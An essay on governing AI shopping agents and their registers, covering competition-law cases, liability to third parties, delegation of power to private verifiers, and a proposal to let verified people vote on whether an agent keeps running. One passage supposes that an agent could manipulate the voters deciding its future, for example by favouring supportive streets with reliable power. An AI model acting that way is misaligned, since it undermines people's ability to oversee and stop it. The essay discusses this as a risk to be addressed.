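Suppose a developer with two employees builds a shopping agent for blind people, and Visa refuses to register it. She can try Mastercard, apply through an intermediary or ask individual shops to admit her agent. If most shops rely on the card networks' registers, asking them individually could take years.

She can't reasonably demand admission, since her agent may have a security flaw. She has a much stronger claim to know the criteria, get a reason for the refusal and have someone who didn't make the decision review it. Visa could fairly object that detailed reasons would teach fraudsters how to pass. It could instead give her the general reason and show the details to the reviewer in confidence. A review would take some staff time, but the refusal could end her business.

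If Visa offers no review, competition law may be her best hope. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a company complained that the American Gas Association had denied the company's gas burner a seal of approval, using tests that were not objective and that competitors influenced. Gas utilities in the association then refused to supply gas for the burner. The US Supreme Court let the case go ahead. A group of payment companies that jointly excluded an agent for the benefit of their own agents would face a similar claim.

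American courts have also held standards bodies responsible for what their participants do. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers with ties to a competitor used the society's name to suggest that Hydrolevel's boiler safety device was dangerous. The Supreme Court held the society liable even though it gained nothing. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against plastic conduit. The proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390, which shows that giving everybody a vote does not guarantee a fair result. The Court refused to treat the recruitment as protected lobbying.

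The blind shoppers' developer would still have a difficult case in the United States, because Visa runs its register alone. Under *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), even a monopolist is generally free to choose whom it deals with. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court required people challenging a card network's rules to show harm to merchants and cardholders taken together. The lack of an appeal isn't enough by itself either, since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) held that a buying cooperative didn't automatically break the law by expelling a member without a hearing.

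FBT Gibbons reads the litigation between Epic Games and Apple as a warning to platforms that stop sellers from telling customers about other ways to buy, at least under California's unfair competition law. A platform might run the same risk if it barred shops from showing lower prices to outside agents, or if it formally allowed this but used warning screens and data limits to make it difficult. The ruling doesn't give developers a general right to enter a platform.

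European law is more promising for her. In *Fra.bo* (2012), a German private body had cancelled the certificate for an Italian company's copper pipe fittings. German law presumed that certified fittings met the legal requirements, and uncertified ones were very hard to sell. The EU's Court of Justice held that the body had to respect the rules on free movement of goods even though it was private. This reasoning could apply to an agent certifier if national law gave its certificates a similar role.

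In *European Superleague Company* (2023), the same court considered the power of football's governing bodies, FIFA and UEFA, to approve rival competitions. It held that a dominant organisation can't use such a power without transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, it held that a dominant company may abuse its position by refusing to make its platform work with another company's app, even if the app could be viable without the platform. Google could still refuse if the connection would threaten security or be technically impossible. If the developer could prove that Visa was dominant in the relevant market, these rulings would give her a serious argument for published criteria and a reasoned decision. She would also need the money to bring the case, which a two-person firm probably doesn't have.

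### A person who never joined

Suppose a shop's certified agent tells a shopper that a cracked kettle is safe, and the kettle later gives a guest at the shopper's home an electric shock. The guest has never visited the shop, used the agent or heard of the certificate. She is not asked to obey the private rules behind the certificate, but they affected her risk because the shop relied on the certificate when it let the agent give advice.

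Neither consent nor the freedom to leave can justify this to her. A certifier's best answer is that its tests make dangerous advice less likely, so the scheme makes people like her safer on average. If true, that is a good reason for the scheme to exist, but it doesn't explain why she should pay her own medical bills.

Unlike the shopper, she can take the shop or the developer to court, because terms that send disputes to private arbitration generally bind only the people who accepted them. But under Connecticut's pilot, a favourable verification could count against her in court, although she had no say in how much risk the verifier considered acceptable.

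A verifier whose findings can affect strangers' lawsuits therefore owes those strangers more than a purely private certifier does. It should publish the risk it accepts and let injured people report failures, whether or not they are anyone's customer. Their lawyers should also be able to examine the full assessment and challenge its methods. The verifier would have to investigate some unfounded complaints, but it would also learn about failures that its customers would prefer not to report.

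### How much public power can a state hand over?

The US Constitution mostly restrains governments, so the developer can't demand due process from Visa's own register. Different limits apply when a legislature gives a private body power over others. Congress had let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave some businesses power over their competitors.

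Four years later, *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* upheld a revised scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a public commission approved them. The court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company calculates how much money a telephone subsidy programme needs, but the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision, so the arrangement was lawful.

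Public review of a private regulator's decision has to come early enough to matter. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA, the private regulator of stockbrokers, from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business, so a later win before the Commission might have been worthless. If Congress required frontier developers to pass a private assessment, a verifier that could shut down a developer without prior public review would invite the same challenge.

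These rulings concern federal power, and states have their own constitutions. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a foundation run by cotton growers tax other growers to fight an insect pest. The court considered, among other things, whether the people affected had adequate representation. Connecticut's pilot looks fairly safe by comparison, because companies can decline to join and a state department must approve each verifier's proposed level of risk. It would look less safe if verification became compulsory and the department approved every proposal without examining it.

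States also can't shield private interests from competition law just by giving them an official title. North Carolina let practising dentists control its dental board, which then drove cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that such a board is immune only if the state actively supervises it. A state that let established agent companies run its verifiers would need to actively supervise them for the same immunity to apply.

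The EU's basic rule on delegating powers dates from *Meroni* (1958). The authority that ran Europe's coal and steel market had handed a scrap metal scheme to private bodies to run. The Court of Justice ruled that the authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it could review, not broad policy choices. By that standard, a private body could check whether an agent leaks data more often than a stated limit allows, but the power to choose that limit would be much harder to delegate.

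This boundary is hard to apply to standards because they contain many such choices. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a European standard written by a private organisation formed part of EU law once the Commission had published a reference to it. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that the public interest required free access to such standards, which their publishers usually sell. The same principle should cover the standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing for the AI Act. A small vendor could then read them for free but would still have had little influence over their content.

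### A vote on whether an agent may run

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes giving affected people direct control over an agent after its release. In each period, verified people contribute a special governance currency either to keep the agent running or to stop it. The result determines how much computing power the agent gets, up to a safety limit that no amount of support can raise. A chip could enforce this by running the agent only under a valid signed licence.

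The formula favours broad support. For each side, it takes the square root of every contribution, adds the roots and squares the total:

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₘ)²

If five supporters contribute 4 units each, their score is (5 × √4)² = 100. One opponent who contributes 36 units scores 36. The supporters outscore the opponent despite contributing only 20 units in total. To run, the agent also needs a minimum level of support and a set margin over its opponents. The margin required to start is larger than the margin required to continue.

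Wealth can still decide the outcome, although Chandra and colleagues say the scheme filters it out. An opponent who contributed 121 units would score 121 and beat all five supporters. Equal allowances of the currency would solve that, but the model doesn't require them. False identities are an even bigger danger. If the opponent with 36 units could pose as nine people contributing 4 each, the score would rise from 36 to 324. The scheme therefore depends on a reliable way to check that each participant is a different human.

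It also suits only some agents. Chandra and colleagues' criteria are a definable community, reversible harm and verifiable outcomes. An agent that allocates a town's electricity fits well, but a personal shopping assistant doesn't, because it serves one person. They identify manipulation as the main unsolved problem, since an agent could influence the people who vote on its future. The town's agent might, for example, give reliable power to the streets that support it.

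The proposal does little for the guest who got the electric shock. The company running the agent would post a bond and lose it if the agent caused verified harm, but the money would go only to harmed people who had helped stop the agent, and the guest didn't know the agent existed. Paying everyone with a verified injury would be fairer but would require a larger bond.

The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from well-managed forests, offers a simpler model. It divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting weight. An agent register could do the same with developers, shops and consumers. Recruiting 230 allies, as the steel companies did, would then swing the vote in at most one chamber. *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non state global governance* (2015) examines why people make stricter democratic demands of private environmental and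 social schemes than of private economic ones. It is hard to see a good reason for this difference in the case of agent registers, since a developer shut out of one can lose as much as a forestry company without a label.

Consumer groups would need money and technical help to use their votes well, and somebody would have to decide which groups qualify. Daugirdas says that developing countries objected to a larger role for campaign groups at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, because some groups from rich countries had a stronger voice there than many small states. The Forest Stewardship Council partly addresses this by splitting the votes in each chamber equally between richer and poorer countries. A global agent register could copy that rule too, but Visa would have to give up some control over its network, and it has no obvious commercial reason to do so.
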